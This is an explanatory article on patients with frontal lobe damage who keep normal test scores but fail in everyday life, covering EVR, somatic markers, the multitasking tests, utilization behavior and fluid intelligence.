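Habib's professor sat in silence until someone spoke to him. Other patients fill their days with activity and do well on tests, but still lose their jobs, savings and marriages. Many of them have damage to the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, which covers the lower part of the medial frontal surface and the adjoining inner part of the orbital surface. In *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Schneider and Koenigs (2017) list tumor surgery, burst aneurysms, strokes and head injuries as the usual causes of this damage. The region has no sharp borders, and the exact damage differs between patients.

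### EVR

The best-known of these patients is an accountant called EVR in the medical literature. When he was 35, surgeons removed a large meningioma, a tumor of the membranes around the brain, and the operation left him with ventromedial damage on both sides. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio published his case in 1985. *A study of the performance of patients with frontal lobe lesions* (Goel, Grafman and colleagues, 1997) quotes their account of what followed.

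After three months of recovery, EVR went back to accounting. He soon started a home-building business with a coworker of doubtful reputation whom the company had fired. The business failed, and he declared bankruptcy. He then worked as a warehouse laborer, a building manager and an accountant, and lost each job. His employers found his basic skills, manners and temper appropriate, but he was late and disorganized. His marriage broke up, and he moved in with his parents.

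Small decisions also went wrong. He needed two hours to get ready for work, and on some days he did nothing but shave and wash his hair. Choosing a restaurant could take hours, because he drove to each one to see how busy it was. Before buying a minor item, he considered brands, prices and methods of payment in depth. He refused to throw out dead houseplants, old phone books or six broken fans.

*The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) gives his IQ as over 130, a score only about 2% of people reach. He also did well on tests of executive function such as verbal fluency (producing as many words as possible from a given letter or category). Goel and colleagues describe his results on the Wechsler intelligence and memory scales only as "above average." According to Schneider and Koenigs, he scored normal or better on virtually every standard test of language,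 intelligence, attention and executive function. He seemed so capable that people thought he was faking an illness, yet his behavior stayed the same for eight years.

EVR is a stronger case than the professor in one respect, because he did well on executive tests too. The professor failed the card-sorting test, so poor problem-solving may explain some of his trouble. EVR is also unlikely to have lost much general intelligence, since he scored above 130 after surgery, although he might have scored even higher before.

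Readers generally take EVR to be "Elliot," the patient Damasio made famous in *Descartes' Error* (1994). The tumor, the high test scores, the bankruptcy and the broken marriage all match, so the two names should count as one case.

EVR went into business, looked for work and drove from restaurant to restaurant without anyone urging him on, so it would be misleading to say he had lost his drive. If anything, he persisted too long, at least with small things. He had trouble judging how much a choice mattered and fitting his activities together, so washing his hair could use up the working day. His case is good evidence that someone can remain highly intelligent after losing the ability to run their life, but weaker evidence that someone can do so after losing the tendency to act.

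Before EVR, in the mid-1970s, Blumer and Benson described several people with damage to the lower prefrontal cortex whose personality and judgment had changed drastically, although standard tests showed little or no intellectual loss that could explain the change. Schneider and Koenigs also cite studies of larger groups with ventromedial damage on both sides of the brain. Those patients tended to have blunted emotions, a low tolerance for frustration, poor decisions, poor insight and impaired goal-directed behavior.

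### The somatic marker hypothesis

Why would someone with an IQ above 130 need hours to choose a restaurant? Damasio's answer is that knowledge and reasoning are not enough for making decisions. Bechara, Damasio and Damasio, in *Emotion, Decision Making and the Orbitofrontal Cortex*, assume that a decision draws on stored knowledge about situations, people, options and outcomes, and that all thinking depends on support from attention, working memory and emotion. The *somatic marker hypothesis* describes what emotion contributes ("somatic" means "of the body"):

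1. A good or bad experience changes the state of the body, for example the heart rate, sweating or tension in the gut.
2. The ventromedial cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state.
3. When a similar situation comes up, the ventromedial cortex reactivates the state, either in the body itself or only in the brain areas that represent the body.
4. The reactivated state marks an option as attractive or alarming, sometimes before the person can explain why.
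5. The person drops the alarming options and reasons about the few that remain.

If damage prevents the second or third step, the patient still knows the facts about each option, but none stands out. EVR could always find another fact about a restaurant to check, and on this account he lacked the feeling that makes other people stop checking.

Two kinds of experiment support the hypothesis. Emotional arousal makes people sweat, and sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, so electrodes on the skin can detect arousal. In 1990 Damasio and his colleagues showed people emotionally charged pictures while recording their skin conductance. Patients with ventromedial damage responded more weakly than both healthy people and patients with other brain damage.

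Four years later, Antoine Bechara and colleagues introduced the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player wins or loses money by drawing cards from four decks. In the standard version, two decks pay $100 per card and two pay $50. Every ten cards also carry penalties totaling $1,250 in a $100 deck and $250 in a $50 deck. The player therefore loses $250 overall for every ten cards from a $100 deck and gains $250 for every ten from a $50 deck.

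Healthy players gradually switched to the decks that paid less per card but made money in the long run. They also began to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck. Patients with ventromedial damage kept drawing from the bad decks and did not sweat beforehand.

The most prominent criticism is that ordinary knowledge could explain healthy players' choices. Bechara's group had argued that the running totals are too hard to track consciously, so something other than deliberate calculation has to guide the choice. But in 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players in more detail and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better. Bechara and his colleagues replied that somatic markers need not be unconscious, and that some patients had correctly identified the bad decks and still chosen from them. This reply answers the objection about awareness, but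 it leaves open whether the skin responses help produce good choices or merely accompany them.

A simpler possible explanation is that the patients struggle to abandon an early preference for the bad decks, which look better at first because they pay more per card. Schneider and Koenigs describe several experiments on *reversal learning* in which patients with ventromedial damage had trouble changing their choices after the values of the options changed. That difficulty alone could keep someone choosing the bad decks, even if the signals from the body were normal.

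Several studies have found that people with dorsolateral damage also do badly at the gambling task, which seems to count against the idea that the task measures a function specific to the ventromedial region. Schneider and Koenigs reply that dorsolateral patients do badly because their damage weakens executive function in general, while ventromedial patients do badly because theirs disturbs the calculation of value. They cite a study that mapped the test scores of 344 people onto the site of their brain damage. Poor gambling scores were associated mainly with ventromedial damage, and poor executive scores with damage to the dorsolateral cortex and the anterior cingulate.

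Other experiments have found that patients with ventromedial damage have trouble judging value in tasks without gambling. Someone who prefers apples to pears and pears to plums should also prefer apples to plums, but these patients are less consistent in such choices. In another study, they kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it. When asked to think of future events in their lives, they named events closer to the present than other people did, and having to wait for a reward lowered its value to them more than it did for others.

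The emotional part of the hypothesis has had mixed results. One study found that such patients reacted normally when researchers induced different moods in the laboratory, and that they had more negative feelings overall. Bechara and Damasio have suggested that the region is needed for emotional responses to the prospect of an event, such as losing money, but not for responses to the event itself. This would explain how a patient could be undeterred by the prospect of bankruptcy but upset when it happened.

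### Six tasks in fifteen minutes

The gambling task gives the player a single goal. In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, Shallice and Burgess (1991) studied what happens when there are several. They gave two new tests, both made up of easy tasks, to three people with head injuries that involved the prefrontal cortex.

In the *Six Elements* test, a person has 15 minutes for six tasks of three types: dictating a description, doing arithmetic and naming pictures. The person can switch tasks at any point but isn't told when to, and some rules restrict the order. There is too little time to finish everything, and the early items in each task earn more than the later ones, so the best strategy is to do a little of all six.

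The *Multiple Errands* test takes place in a real shopping area. The person has to buy several things, collect some information and be at a certain place at a certain time, all while obeying a list of rules. The examiner follows and records four types of error:

- **Inefficiency:** a better strategy was available.
- **Rule break:** the person violated one of the stated rules.
- **Interpretation failure:** the person misunderstood what a task required.
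- **Task failure:** the person did not do a task or did not complete it satisfactorily.

All three patients had severe difficulty with both tests, typically because they spent too long on individual tasks. Yet all three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on other tests of frontal function. The third patient's result is harder to interpret because a broader executive problem might have contributed.

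Shallice and Burgess concluded that neither poor memory nor poor motivation could explain the failures. Poor motivation is unlikely because the patients worked on one task at the expense of the others, whereas a person who did not care about the test would probably do little of anything. Burgess and colleagues later observed that such patients can describe their plans and remember what they did, yet still not carry out what they intended. Shallice and Burgess proposed that the patients could not reactivate an intention after a delay unless something in the situation signaled it. In Shallice's wider theory, a "supervisory system" provides this kind of control when habit is not enough.

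### An errand list, step by step

The following list and patient are invented, but the scoring follows the Multiple Errands test. The list has six tasks:

- Buy a loaf of bread.
- Buy a birthday card.
- Buy a stamp.
- Write down the price of a pound of tomatoes.
- Write down the library's closing time.
- Meet the examiner under the town clock 15 minutes after the start.

The only rule is not to enter any shop twice. A good plan is to get the bread and the tomato price in one visit to the grocery store, the card and stamp in one visit to the post office, and then pass the library on the way to the clock.

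| Minute | What the patient does | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Repeats all six tasks and the rule correctly | No error |
| 2–11 | Compares birthday cards at the post office, buys one and leaves without a stamp | Inefficiency; task failure |
| 12 | Buys bread at the grocery store | No error |
| 13 | Remembers the tomatoes outside, goes back in and writes down the price | Rule break |
| 15–17 | Reads the library's notice while the examiner waits under the clock | Task failure |

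She completes four of the six tasks and makes four errors, none because a task was too hard. She knows what a stamp is and can tell the time. A rack of cards keeps reminding her to choose a card, but nothing in front of her reminds her of the stamp at minute 11 or the clock at minute 15. For those, she has to interrupt what she is doing to act on an earlier decision, which intelligence tests rarely require.

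### Do these tests pick out a particular kind of damage?

The head injuries in the 1991 study were not localized enough to show which part of the frontal lobes mattered. In *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Tranel, Hathaway-Nepple and Anderson (2007) gave both tests to nine patients with ventromedial damage on both sides. They compared them with eight patients who had other prefrontal damage, 17 with damage outside the prefrontal cortex and 20 healthy people. The groups did not differ significantly in IQ or on standard executive tests.

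At a shopping mall, the ventromedial group attempted fewer errands than the healthy group and failed more of them. They also made more total errors than both the healthy people and the patients with damage outside the prefrontal cortex. But their total errors did not differ significantly from those of patients with other prefrontal damage. With only eight or nine people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference. Still, the result supports a link with prefrontal damage better than a link with the ventromedial region alone.

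The Six Elements test did not separate the groups. The ventromedial patients attempted 3.7 tasks on average and healthy people 4.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Tranel and colleagues ran this test in a laboratory and watched through a one-way window. The mall had more distractions and more ways to go wrong, which may be why the test there revealed more. Tranel and colleagues doubted that either test adds enough to ordinary executive tests to justify the time it takes in a clinic.

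A normal IQ can hide a loss of fluid intelligence, so poor performance on the mall task could also partly reflect weaker reasoning. Later group studies, some using a similar "Hotel task," adjust statistically for fluid intelligence.

### Problems without a right answer

Shallice and Burgess gave their patients a list of tasks, but in much of adult life people have to decide what the tasks are. Goel and colleagues describe a problem as having three parts: the current situation, the goal, and the permitted ways of getting from one to the other. In a *well-structured* problem, such as the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between pegs under fixed rules, all three are specified. In an *ill-structured* problem, at least one is missing or incomplete. In York University's *The Differential Roles of the Prefrontal Cortex in Real-World Problem Solving*, Goel uses the example of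 a dinner for a guest. The host has to decide how much impressing the guest matters, whether to serve three courses or four, and whether to cook, hire a caterer or ask everyone to bring a dish. The host must define a successful dinner before working out how to achieve it.

Goel and colleagues studied problems like this by asking ten men with prefrontal damage to help an imaginary young couple with their finances. Eight had received penetrating head wounds in the Vietnam War. The couple wanted to balance their budget, buy a home within two years, send their children to college in 15 to 20 years and retire in 35. The men thought aloud while they worked. An experimenter answered their questions and offered to do the calculations, so neither arithmetic nor missing facts should have held them back.

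The patients' average IQ was 101. They handled individual steps reasonably well, but their overall plans were poor. They had trouble organizing the problem and dividing their effort among its stages. The lack of right answers and of an official stopping point also troubled them, and they always ended the session before they had worked out the details and met all the goals. They found it hard to judge their own progress, and they did not take full advantage of being able to negotiate some limits, such as how much the couple spent.

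Goel and colleagues suggest that four more basic problems could explain these results without a separate loss of "planning": poor access to stored knowledge of how events usually unfold, difficulty generalizing from particular cases, failure to switch between ways of thinking, and poor judgment about whether a plan is complete. The healthy comparison group matched the patients in age and education, but the study gives no IQ scores for the comparison group, so some of the gap between the groups could reflect a difference in general intelligence.

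The case of an architect partly avoids this weakness, because he was working in his own profession. Goel and Jordan Grafman asked this man, who had damage to the right prefrontal cortex, to redesign their laboratory space, and gave the same job to a healthy architect of similar age and education. The patient understood the assignment and called it "a very simple problem." He still had a sophisticated knowledge of architecture and used it skillfully while working out what the design needed to achieve.

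But he could not get from defining the problem to solving it. He did not start a preliminary design until two-thirds of the session had passed. He then produced three separate fragments but did not develop them or turn them into alternatives. The abstract ideas from his earlier analysis did not carry over into the drawings, and he never got to working out details.

Goel argues that early design work depends on "lateral" moves from one rough idea to a different one, and that a designer has to keep ideas vague for a while to make them. Someone who can only work with precise ideas would list requirements well but sketch badly. On this view, the architect had lost a kind of thinking, so the case would show that professional knowledge and analysis can survive without the ability to generate a solution. It would not show that the architect's reasoning as a whole was intact and only its use had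 failed.

One comparison architect is also a small sample, since healthy designers differ in how they work. But a practicing architect could normally produce something more than three unrelated fragments for a job he considered very simple.

### The frontal lobe paradox in the clinic

Clinicians use the term *frontal lobe paradox* for the gap between good performance in the test room and failure in everyday life. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber used an older name, the "knowing-doing dissociation," in 1964. The gap matters most when a professional has to decide whether someone can live without help.

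A short interview is a poor way to find out whether patients can organize their lives, because the interviewer chooses the topic, asks one question at a time and notices when an answer wanders off. A hospital ward provides similar help all day. Nurses bring the medication, meals arrive on schedule, and a therapist comes to the bedside for exercise. An article in The Conversation compares this structure to a substitute for the patient's frontal lobes. A patient can therefore look ready to go home because of the ward's routine, which they will lose when they leave.

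Patients may also sincerely deny that they need help, because frontal damage can impair their ability to notice their own mistakes. A relative who has watched the patient try to cook or pay bills often knows more about the problem than the patient or the interviewer.

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person has the capacity to make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a choice. When someone refuses care, social workers and care managers usually judge whether they meet this test. Many of these assessors have little or no training in brain injury, and they tend to rely on a short face-to-face conversation. An article in The Conversation describes a woman with a significant brain injury who persuaded several professionals that she could safely live alone. She could not make her own meals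 or remember to take medication she needed to stay alive, and she died at home soon afterward.

The hard part of the legal test is judging whether a patient can "use or weigh" information. Suppose an assessor asks a patient what she would do if her tablets ran out, and she says she would call the pharmacy. Her answer is sensible and shows that she understood the question. But if she has let the tablets run out three times this month without calling anyone, her answer is poor evidence of what she will do. It is also poor evidence that she weighed the risk realistically when she refused help.

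Assessors can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that someone lacks capacity when she has it. The Act presumes that adults have capacity, and it does not allow anyone to treat a decision as proof of incapacity merely because it is unwise. Many people with healthy brains make unwise decisions, such as choosing the wrong business partner. Failing to carry out a decision is also different from being unable to make one, and someone who cannot organize her medication may still be able to decide where she wants to live. Assessors should consider evidence of everyday failures, but they still need to judge whether the person can make the particular decision in question.

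*Navigating the "frontal lobe paradox"* (Elkana, 2024) recommends adding real-life tasks to the usual tests. An examiner might ask a patient to make a cup of coffee, give no further instructions, and watch whether the patient asks where the kitchen is, starts without a prompt, and moves on from boiling the water to finding the milk and a spoon. To test organization, the examiner could ask the patient to plan a dinner party with a guest list, a budget and dietary restrictions. These tasks can reveal different problems in patients with similar test scores. One patient may never get up to make the coffee, while another may boil the water and then start tidying the cupboard.

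Elkana's tasks are suggestions, and no scores from healthy people have been published for comparison. She argues that an examiner can judge success by whether the patient achieves the task's goal. That works for making a cup of coffee, where the result is easy to check, but less well for planning a dinner party. Many healthy people would go over budget or forget the vegetarian guest, so without comparison scores an examiner could mistake ordinary disorganization for brain damage. A written party plan also tests only part of the problem, because some patients can describe a good plan and then not follow it.

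There is little direct research on the paradox. Newstead and colleagues screened more than 20,000 search results and found only 28 relevant documents. Nearly half of the academic texts published since 2000 were position articles, which argue for a view without new data, and several of these cited one another or a few old case studies. The search may have missed experiments that use other names for the same problem, and one person did most of the screening. No one disputes that some patients test well but cannot organize their lives, yet these documents provide no reliable figure for how many. An assessor who meets a fluent patient with frontal damage therefore cannot quantify the chance that the interview is misleading.

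## Patients whose actions are triggered by whatever is in front of them

The shopper in the invented errand list forgot the stamp because nothing in front of her brought it to mind. Some patients with frontal damage have a different problem, called *utilization behavior*. They grasp and use objects because the objects are present, without being asked to and without a purpose of their own. Unlike Habib's silent professor, these patients start acting readily, but what they do depends heavily on what is nearby.

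### Lhermitte's bedside test

The French neurologist François Lhermitte named the behavior in 1983. His test, which Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone (2014), in *Utilization Behavior*, quote from his paper, needs only a few household objects:

1. The examiner moves objects about within the patient's sight but far from the hands, so that the patient has to make a large movement to take one.
2. When the patient's hands are free, the examiner shows a useful object, such as a drinking glass, and brings it within reach of one hand.
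3. The examiner gives no instructions and watches what happens.

In *Contrôle exécutif et comportement d'utilisation d'objets*, Jérémy Besnard and colleagues add that the examiner also stimulates the patient's palm and fingers.

Lhermitte's patients took the objects they were shown and used them, whereas most people shown a glass would ask what they were supposed to do with it. A patient of this kind who sees a pair of eyeglasses may put them on. In *'Utilization behaviour' and its relation to lesions of the frontal lobes* (1983), Lhermitte wrote that for these patients, presenting an object implies "the order to grasp and use" it.

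The patients had damage to the left frontal lobe, the right or both. The damage ranged from the front of the lobe to the strip at the back that controls movement, and some patients had damage to the caudate nucleus. Lhermitte explained the behavior as a loss of balance between dependence on the outside world and independence from it. He proposed that the parietal lobes, which lie behind the frontal lobes and process touch and the position of objects, promote reaching toward things, and that the frontal lobes normally restrain this tendency.

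A patient with utilization behavior does something appropriate to the object. Iaccarino and colleagues give the example of hanging a picture, which takes several steps in the right order. This differs from the grasp reflex of infants and some brain-damaged adults, in which the hand closes on whatever touches the palm and sometimes cannot let go.

### Imitation, and a house described as a museum

Lhermitte published two more papers in 1986. In the first, he and two colleagues studied 75 patients for both utilization and *imitation behavior*, in which patients copy the examiner's gestures without being asked. They thought the two behaviors had a common basis and that utilization was the later stage of the same decline. They reported damage to areas including the caudate nucleus, the medial frontal lobe and the thalamus.

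In the second paper, Lhermitte described two patients in everyday settings. When he told them his home was a museum, they stared at the furniture and commented on each picture. He called their condition *environmental dependency syndrome* and described it as a disorder of personal autonomy.

A single remark, rather than a picture placed in their hands, changed how the two patients behaved toward a whole apartment. To respond as they did, they had to understand the remark and know how people behave in museums, so a simple reflex is an unlikely explanation. But they were guests in their doctor's home, and a polite guest might also look at the pictures if the host called the place a museum. With only two patients and no healthy visitors for comparison, it is hard to tell how unusual their behavior was.

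Later reports describe patients who took on entire roles. One was a former teacher with damage to both frontal lobes from moyamoya disease, a narrowing of the brain's arteries. When doctors brought him into a lecture room with a board and pens, he acted as the teacher and treated the doctors as his pupils. Another, a 65-year-old politician and amateur actor, had brain damage from a cardiac arrest and played whatever part suited the setting. Both men drew on well-practiced skills. Without records of how they behaved in neutral places, we cannot tell how much the setting caused their performances and how much it merely gave them an opportunity to perform.

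### When the examiner's gesture looks like a request

The main weakness of Lhermitte's test is that when a doctor silently holds out a glass, the patient could reasonably conclude that the doctor wants him to take it. Shallice, Burgess and colleagues (1989) tried to avoid this problem in *The origins of utilisation behaviour*. They studied a man with damage to the lower medial part of both frontal lobes. He used objects when tested with Lhermitte's procedure, but he also used irrelevant objects during other tasks, when no one had drawn his attention to them.

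They called the first form *induced* utilization behavior and the second *incidental*. The difference matters because in the induced form the patient may have no competing goal. He is sitting in front of a doctor with nothing else to do, and he may reasonably guess that the doctor wants him to use the glass. In the incidental form, nobody has asked him to use the object, and he has already accepted a task that gives him no reason to touch it. If he uses it anyway, his current goal has failed to control his behavior.

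Incidental handling of objects can be hard to interpret, since many healthy people click a pen while listening to someone. Shallice and colleagues sorted the patient's actions into toying, complex toying and coherent activity. Coherent activity, which means using an object for its normal function, is the hardest to dismiss as fidgeting.

The man used objects most often in the brief intervals between tasks, and more often during tasks that involved listening and speaking than during tasks that used the eyes and hands. The episodes during tasks are stronger evidence that an object overrode a goal than those in the intervals, when he had no instructions to follow. The overall pattern fits a theory that Shallice had already developed with the psychologist Donald Norman.

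### How actions compete

Norman and Shallice (1980), in *Attention to Action*, wanted to explain how people manage to do familiar things without thinking about them and why they sometimes do the wrong thing. Their model works as follows:

1. A person has a stored routine, or *schema*, for each well-practiced action. A large schema, such as the one for driving, activates smaller ones, such as those for braking and steering.
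2. Cues in the surroundings activate schemas. The better the cues match the conditions for an action, the more activation its schema receives.
3. Schemas compete. Those that need the same hand, or the same mental resources, inhibit one another. Norman and Shallice call this competition *contention scheduling*.
4. A schema takes control when its activation passes a threshold. It then normally runs until it reaches its goal, unless something blocks it or switches it off.
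5. A *supervisory attentional system* can raise or lower the activation of any schema. It has no other means of control, so it can only bias the competition.

Motivation is a separate influence in the model. It acts more slowly than attention and favors schemas that serve long-term goals.

The first four steps are enough for routine actions. The supervisor is needed when someone has to plan, correct a mistake, do something new or dangerous, or resist a habit or temptation. It can lapse in healthy people too. One of the two theorists had decided not to take another bite of a very rich dessert, but stopped paying attention for a moment and ate it.

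An example with invented numbers shows why the same damage could cause both unwanted action and inactivity. For simplicity, suppose that schemas don't compete and that each one takes control when its activation is above 5.

| Situation | Cues | Motivation | Supervisor | Total with supervisor | Total without supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking from a glass on the desk during an interview | 6 | 0 | −4 | 2 | 6 |
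| Leaving an empty room to call a sister | 0 | 2 | +4 | 6 | 2 |

A healthy person who intends to make a phone call ignores a nearby glass of water and makes the call. Someone without a working supervisory system drinks the water, because nothing counteracts the cue. Alone in an empty room, the same person stays put, because there is no cue and the slow push from motivation is too weak without help.

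Norman and Shallice used similar reasoning to explain why patients with frontal damage can be both too persistent and too distractible. If one schema is much more active than the rest, the patient cannot stop following it. If several are about equally active, small changes in the surroundings keep switching the patient from one to another.

The theory also accounts for when Shallice's patient used objects. Between tasks, no strong schema competed with the one an object triggered. While he listened and answered, his hands were free, so a schema for using them had less competition than during a drawing or pointing task. The researchers interpreted their results within this model, so the fit is not surprising, but the model could not easily have explained him using objects most often while his hands were busy.

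### Two kinds of inactivity

The model is worse at explaining the patients who sit still all day. If they were inactive only because their supervisor was weak, they should still respond to strong cues. But the young woman on the beach did not move even when the sun was burning her. In the table's terms, she seems to have lost more than the +4.

Damage deep in the brain may affect the competition itself. Norman and Shallice tentatively linked contention scheduling to the basal ganglia and to dopamine. If damage there raised the threshold from 5 to 10, for instance, only a very strong cue such as a direct instruction might exceed it, much as in Levy and Dubois's account. This extension is speculative, but it would explain why one patient acts on everything in sight and another acts on nothing, although both depend on their surroundings to get started.

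The neurologist Gary Goldberg proposed a different division in 1985. In his theory, a system in the medial frontal lobe, including the anterior cingulate, produces actions that come from within, and a lateral system produces actions that respond to outside events. Damage to the medial system would reduce intended action, causing akinetic mutism in severe cases, and leave the lateral system in control. As this theory would predict, one patient had utilization behavior after strokes on both sides of the brain in the *supplementary motor area*, a medial region that helps prepare movement.

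Neither theory gives each disorder its own anatomical site. Researchers have reported utilization behavior after damage to the caudate, the thalamus or the white matter beneath the frontal cortex, but damage to the caudate or thalamus can also produce abulia or auto-activation deficit. The disorder a patient develops must therefore depend on more than which structure is damaged.

Norman and Shallice stated their model only in words, which makes it easy to fit to a patient after the fact. Cooper and Shallice (2000), in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, therefore built a computer version. The program carried out an everyday sequence of actions correctly, and when they damaged it, it made mistakes like those of patients with *action disorganization syndrome*.

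These patients cannot get through even routine tasks. One of them, HH, had damage mostly in the right medial frontal lobe, with some on the left. Over 28 videotaped breakfasts, he put oatmeal into his coffee mug nine times and butter, salt and orange juice twice each, though he could recognize all of these things. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work and can break down realistically. But HH had an appropriate goal and used the wrong objects for it. This is close to the reverse of utilization behavior, in which patients use objects correctly for a goal they never had.

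### How common is it?

Lhermitte considered imitation and utilization behavior frequent and reliable signs of frontal disease. De Renzi and colleagues tested this claim in *Imitation and Utilization Behavior* (1996), examining 78 patients with localized damage in one or both hemispheres over two sessions. Later researchers cite the study as confirmation that such behavior is characteristic of damage to the frontal lobes or their connections with the striatum. How often it occurs depends greatly on the method of testing.

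Besnard, Allain and colleagues (2010), in *Utilization behavior*, compared the induced and incidental tests with a new one, *verbal generation*, in 25 patients with frontal damage, 10 with damage toward the back of the brain and 35 healthy people. In the new test, the patient describes how to do an everyday activity, and while he is talking, the examiner suddenly uncovers some objects, which may or may not be related to that activity. The idea is that talking about an action and seeing an object will each activate the same routine. The new test brought out utilization behavior efficiently, and the content of the task affected whether patients showed it.

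In 2011 the same group tested 60 patients with all three methods. Among the 30 with frontal damage, 12 showed utilization behavior with verbal generation and 3 with Lhermitte's procedure. None of the 60 showed it with the incidental method, which gives the clearest evidence of lost control. Shallice's patient may therefore be rare, at least among people with damage from strokes, tumors and injuries.

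The figure of 12 out of 30 is hard to interpret, because if someone asks you to explain how you brush your teeth and then uncovers a toothbrush, you might well pick it up to demonstrate. The method adds a second source of activation, as its inventors intended, but it also seems to add a second hint to use the object.

Studies of *frontotemporal dementia*, a degenerative disease of the frontal and temporal lobes, report much higher rates. Ghosh and Dutt found utilization behavior in 80% of their patients with the disease and in no one with Alzheimer's disease. In a later study, Ghosh and colleagues reported it in 78% of patients with the type of frontotemporal dementia that mainly affects behavior, and the incidental form of utilization behavior in 66%. They also counted behavior in the patients' histories, so their rates cover far more than one clinic session.

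Bathgate and colleagues never saw the behavior in either disease. Their patients had been ill longer, 4.2 years on average rather than 2.5, but scored higher on a short test of general cognition, so differences between the patients may explain part of the gap. Researchers who later observed people with frontotemporal dementia in a waiting room expected to see such behavior and did not. One study found incidental utilization in two-thirds of patients and another found it in none of the patients with the same disease, so the two studies probably did not measure it the same way.

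Some people without known frontal injuries also show imitation and utilization behavior. In 1993 Lhermitte examined 60 patients on a psychiatric ward and found one or both behaviors in 18, all of whom had major depression. In another study, boys with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) used objects more often than other boys and began sooner. A separate ADHD study linked the behavior to how familiar and visible the objects were. The tendency seems to vary by degree in the population, which fits a competition between cues and control better than an all-or-nothing effect that only brain damage can cause.

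### Are patients only doing what they think the examiner wants?

Besnard's group proposed in 2011 that utilization behavior occurs partly because patients act on what they believe the examiner wants. They may misjudge this because of damage to *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people think and want. When a doctor silently holds out a glass, a patient who misses the ambiguity treats it as an instruction instead of asking what the doctor means, as a healthy person would.

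Three findings favor this explanation:

- Every patient in the 2011 study who showed the behavior did so when an examiner was presenting objects, and no one did so when the objects were just lying around.
- Patients who depended on their surroundings did no worse on tests of executive function than other frontal patients, except that they took longer on the Stroop test. If a failing supervisor were the whole explanation, their scores should have been clearly lower.
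- The model of competing routines does not readily explain imitation. Copying a stranger's odd gesture is not a well-practiced response to an object.

But social compliance does not explain Shallice's patient, who used things no one had offered him, or the patients with incidental utilization in Ghosh's study. Some patients also continue, or soon start again, after the examiner tells them to stop, which is hard to explain as compliance. Iaccarino and colleagues would attribute some of these cases to a grasp reflex, since a patient who can't stop handling an object may be unable to release it.

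The two explanations probably apply to different patients. Compliance could account for much of what Lhermitte's original test picks up, and a loss of control could account for the rarer incidental cases. The distinction matters beyond diagnosis, since a patient who drinks because he thinks the doctor wants him to still has a goal, though a mistaken one. His intelligence can be tested only because he is willing to go along with an examiner in the same way.

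### Intelligence and borrowed goals

There is little evidence about how intelligent these patients are. Iaccarino and colleagues' review of three decades of cases contains no IQ scores. The patients with dementia in Ghosh and Dutt's study were clearly impaired. They averaged 17 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short screening test on which scores below about 24 usually suggest a problem.

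The better evidence is the 2011 comparison of executive tests. Frontal patients with and without the behavior had similar scores, but both groups could have been impaired, and the tests measure reasoning only indirectly. Besnard and colleagues argue for a dissociation between executive control and utilization behavior, which seems fair as long as "executive control" means performance on tests. No patient here is comparable to LD, who had average fluid intelligence but a severe lack of drive.

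Patients with utilization behavior usually say they wanted to do what they did. People with an *anarchic hand*, by contrast, complain that one hand is moving on its own and may use the other to stop it. To explain this, the psychologist Chris Frith and his colleagues propose that the brain compares the result a person wants with the predicted and actual results of a movement. If damage leaves a patient without a wanted result to compare, no mismatch can occur, and whatever he does will feel intended. On this view, patients who say they wanted to do something are sincere, but their saying so is not good evidence that they wanted to before they acted.

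Iaccarino and colleagues describe the same movements as goal-directed in one passage and attribute them to an absence of goals in another. Both descriptions can be right. Pouring water and drinking it has an end point, and the patient chooses the correct steps to get there, which HH could not do with his coffee. But he seems to lack a larger goal, formed before he saw the glass, that could have led him to leave it alone.

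Taking the glass away before the patient drinks could help show whether he is thirsty or only responding to the glass in front of him. He was probably thirsty if he goes to look for another glass, and probably not if he picks up a nearby pen and starts writing.

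## Group studies of frontal damage, fluid intelligence and goal neglect

Very few of the patients described so far took a test of fluid intelligence. LD, the kitchen aide who scored 99 on Raven's Matrices, is an exception. For most of the others, the evidence that their intelligence survived is a Wechsler IQ or a neurologist's impression. Because a Wechsler IQ also reflects old knowledge such as vocabulary, it can stay high after a loss of fluid intelligence. In some famous cases, intelligence might therefore appear preserved mainly because of the test used.

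### Two IQs in the same patient

In 1995 John Duncan, Paul Burgess and Hazel Emslie compared patients' scores on the Wechsler scales and Cattell's Culture Fair test. The Culture Fair test has four timed sets of geometrical puzzles, in which the person continues a series, picks the odd one out, completes a matrix or matches a spatial relation. It depends little on vocabulary or schooling. Three patients with frontal damage had high Wechsler scores but much lower Culture Fair scores. Five patients with damage elsewhere had no such gap.

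Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) point out in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* that this sample was too small to generalize from, or to compare damage on the left and right. Part of the gap between scores may also be statistical, because people with a very high score on one test tend to score closer to the average on another, with or without brain damage. If two tests correlate at 0.8, people with an IQ of 130 on one will average about 124 on the other. This effect is too small to explain a very large gap, and the five comparison patients had no gap, but eight people are too few to separate this effect from that of the damage.

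The 1995 result suggested an answer to the old question of why patients with frontal damage could fail the Wisconsin card sorting test and still have a normal IQ. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* describes this answer but also notes that Daniel Tranel and colleagues found no evidence that frontal damage lowered scores on the matrix puzzles from the Wechsler scales. Settling the question required larger groups of patients.

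### Knowing a rule without following it

In 1996 Duncan and other colleagues published an experiment on *goal neglect*, which means failing to act on a task rule that one has understood and can still state. In their task, pairs of characters flash up on a screen, with one character on the left and one on the right. Some are letters and some are digits. One trial goes like this:

1. A written message tells the person to watch the left side or the right side.
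2. Ten pairs appear in quick succession. The person reads aloud any letter on the chosen side and ignores everything else.
3. A plus or minus sign appears briefly in the center. A plus means "watch the right side from now on," and a minus means "watch the left."
4. Three more pairs appear, and the person reads aloud the letters on the side the sign indicates.

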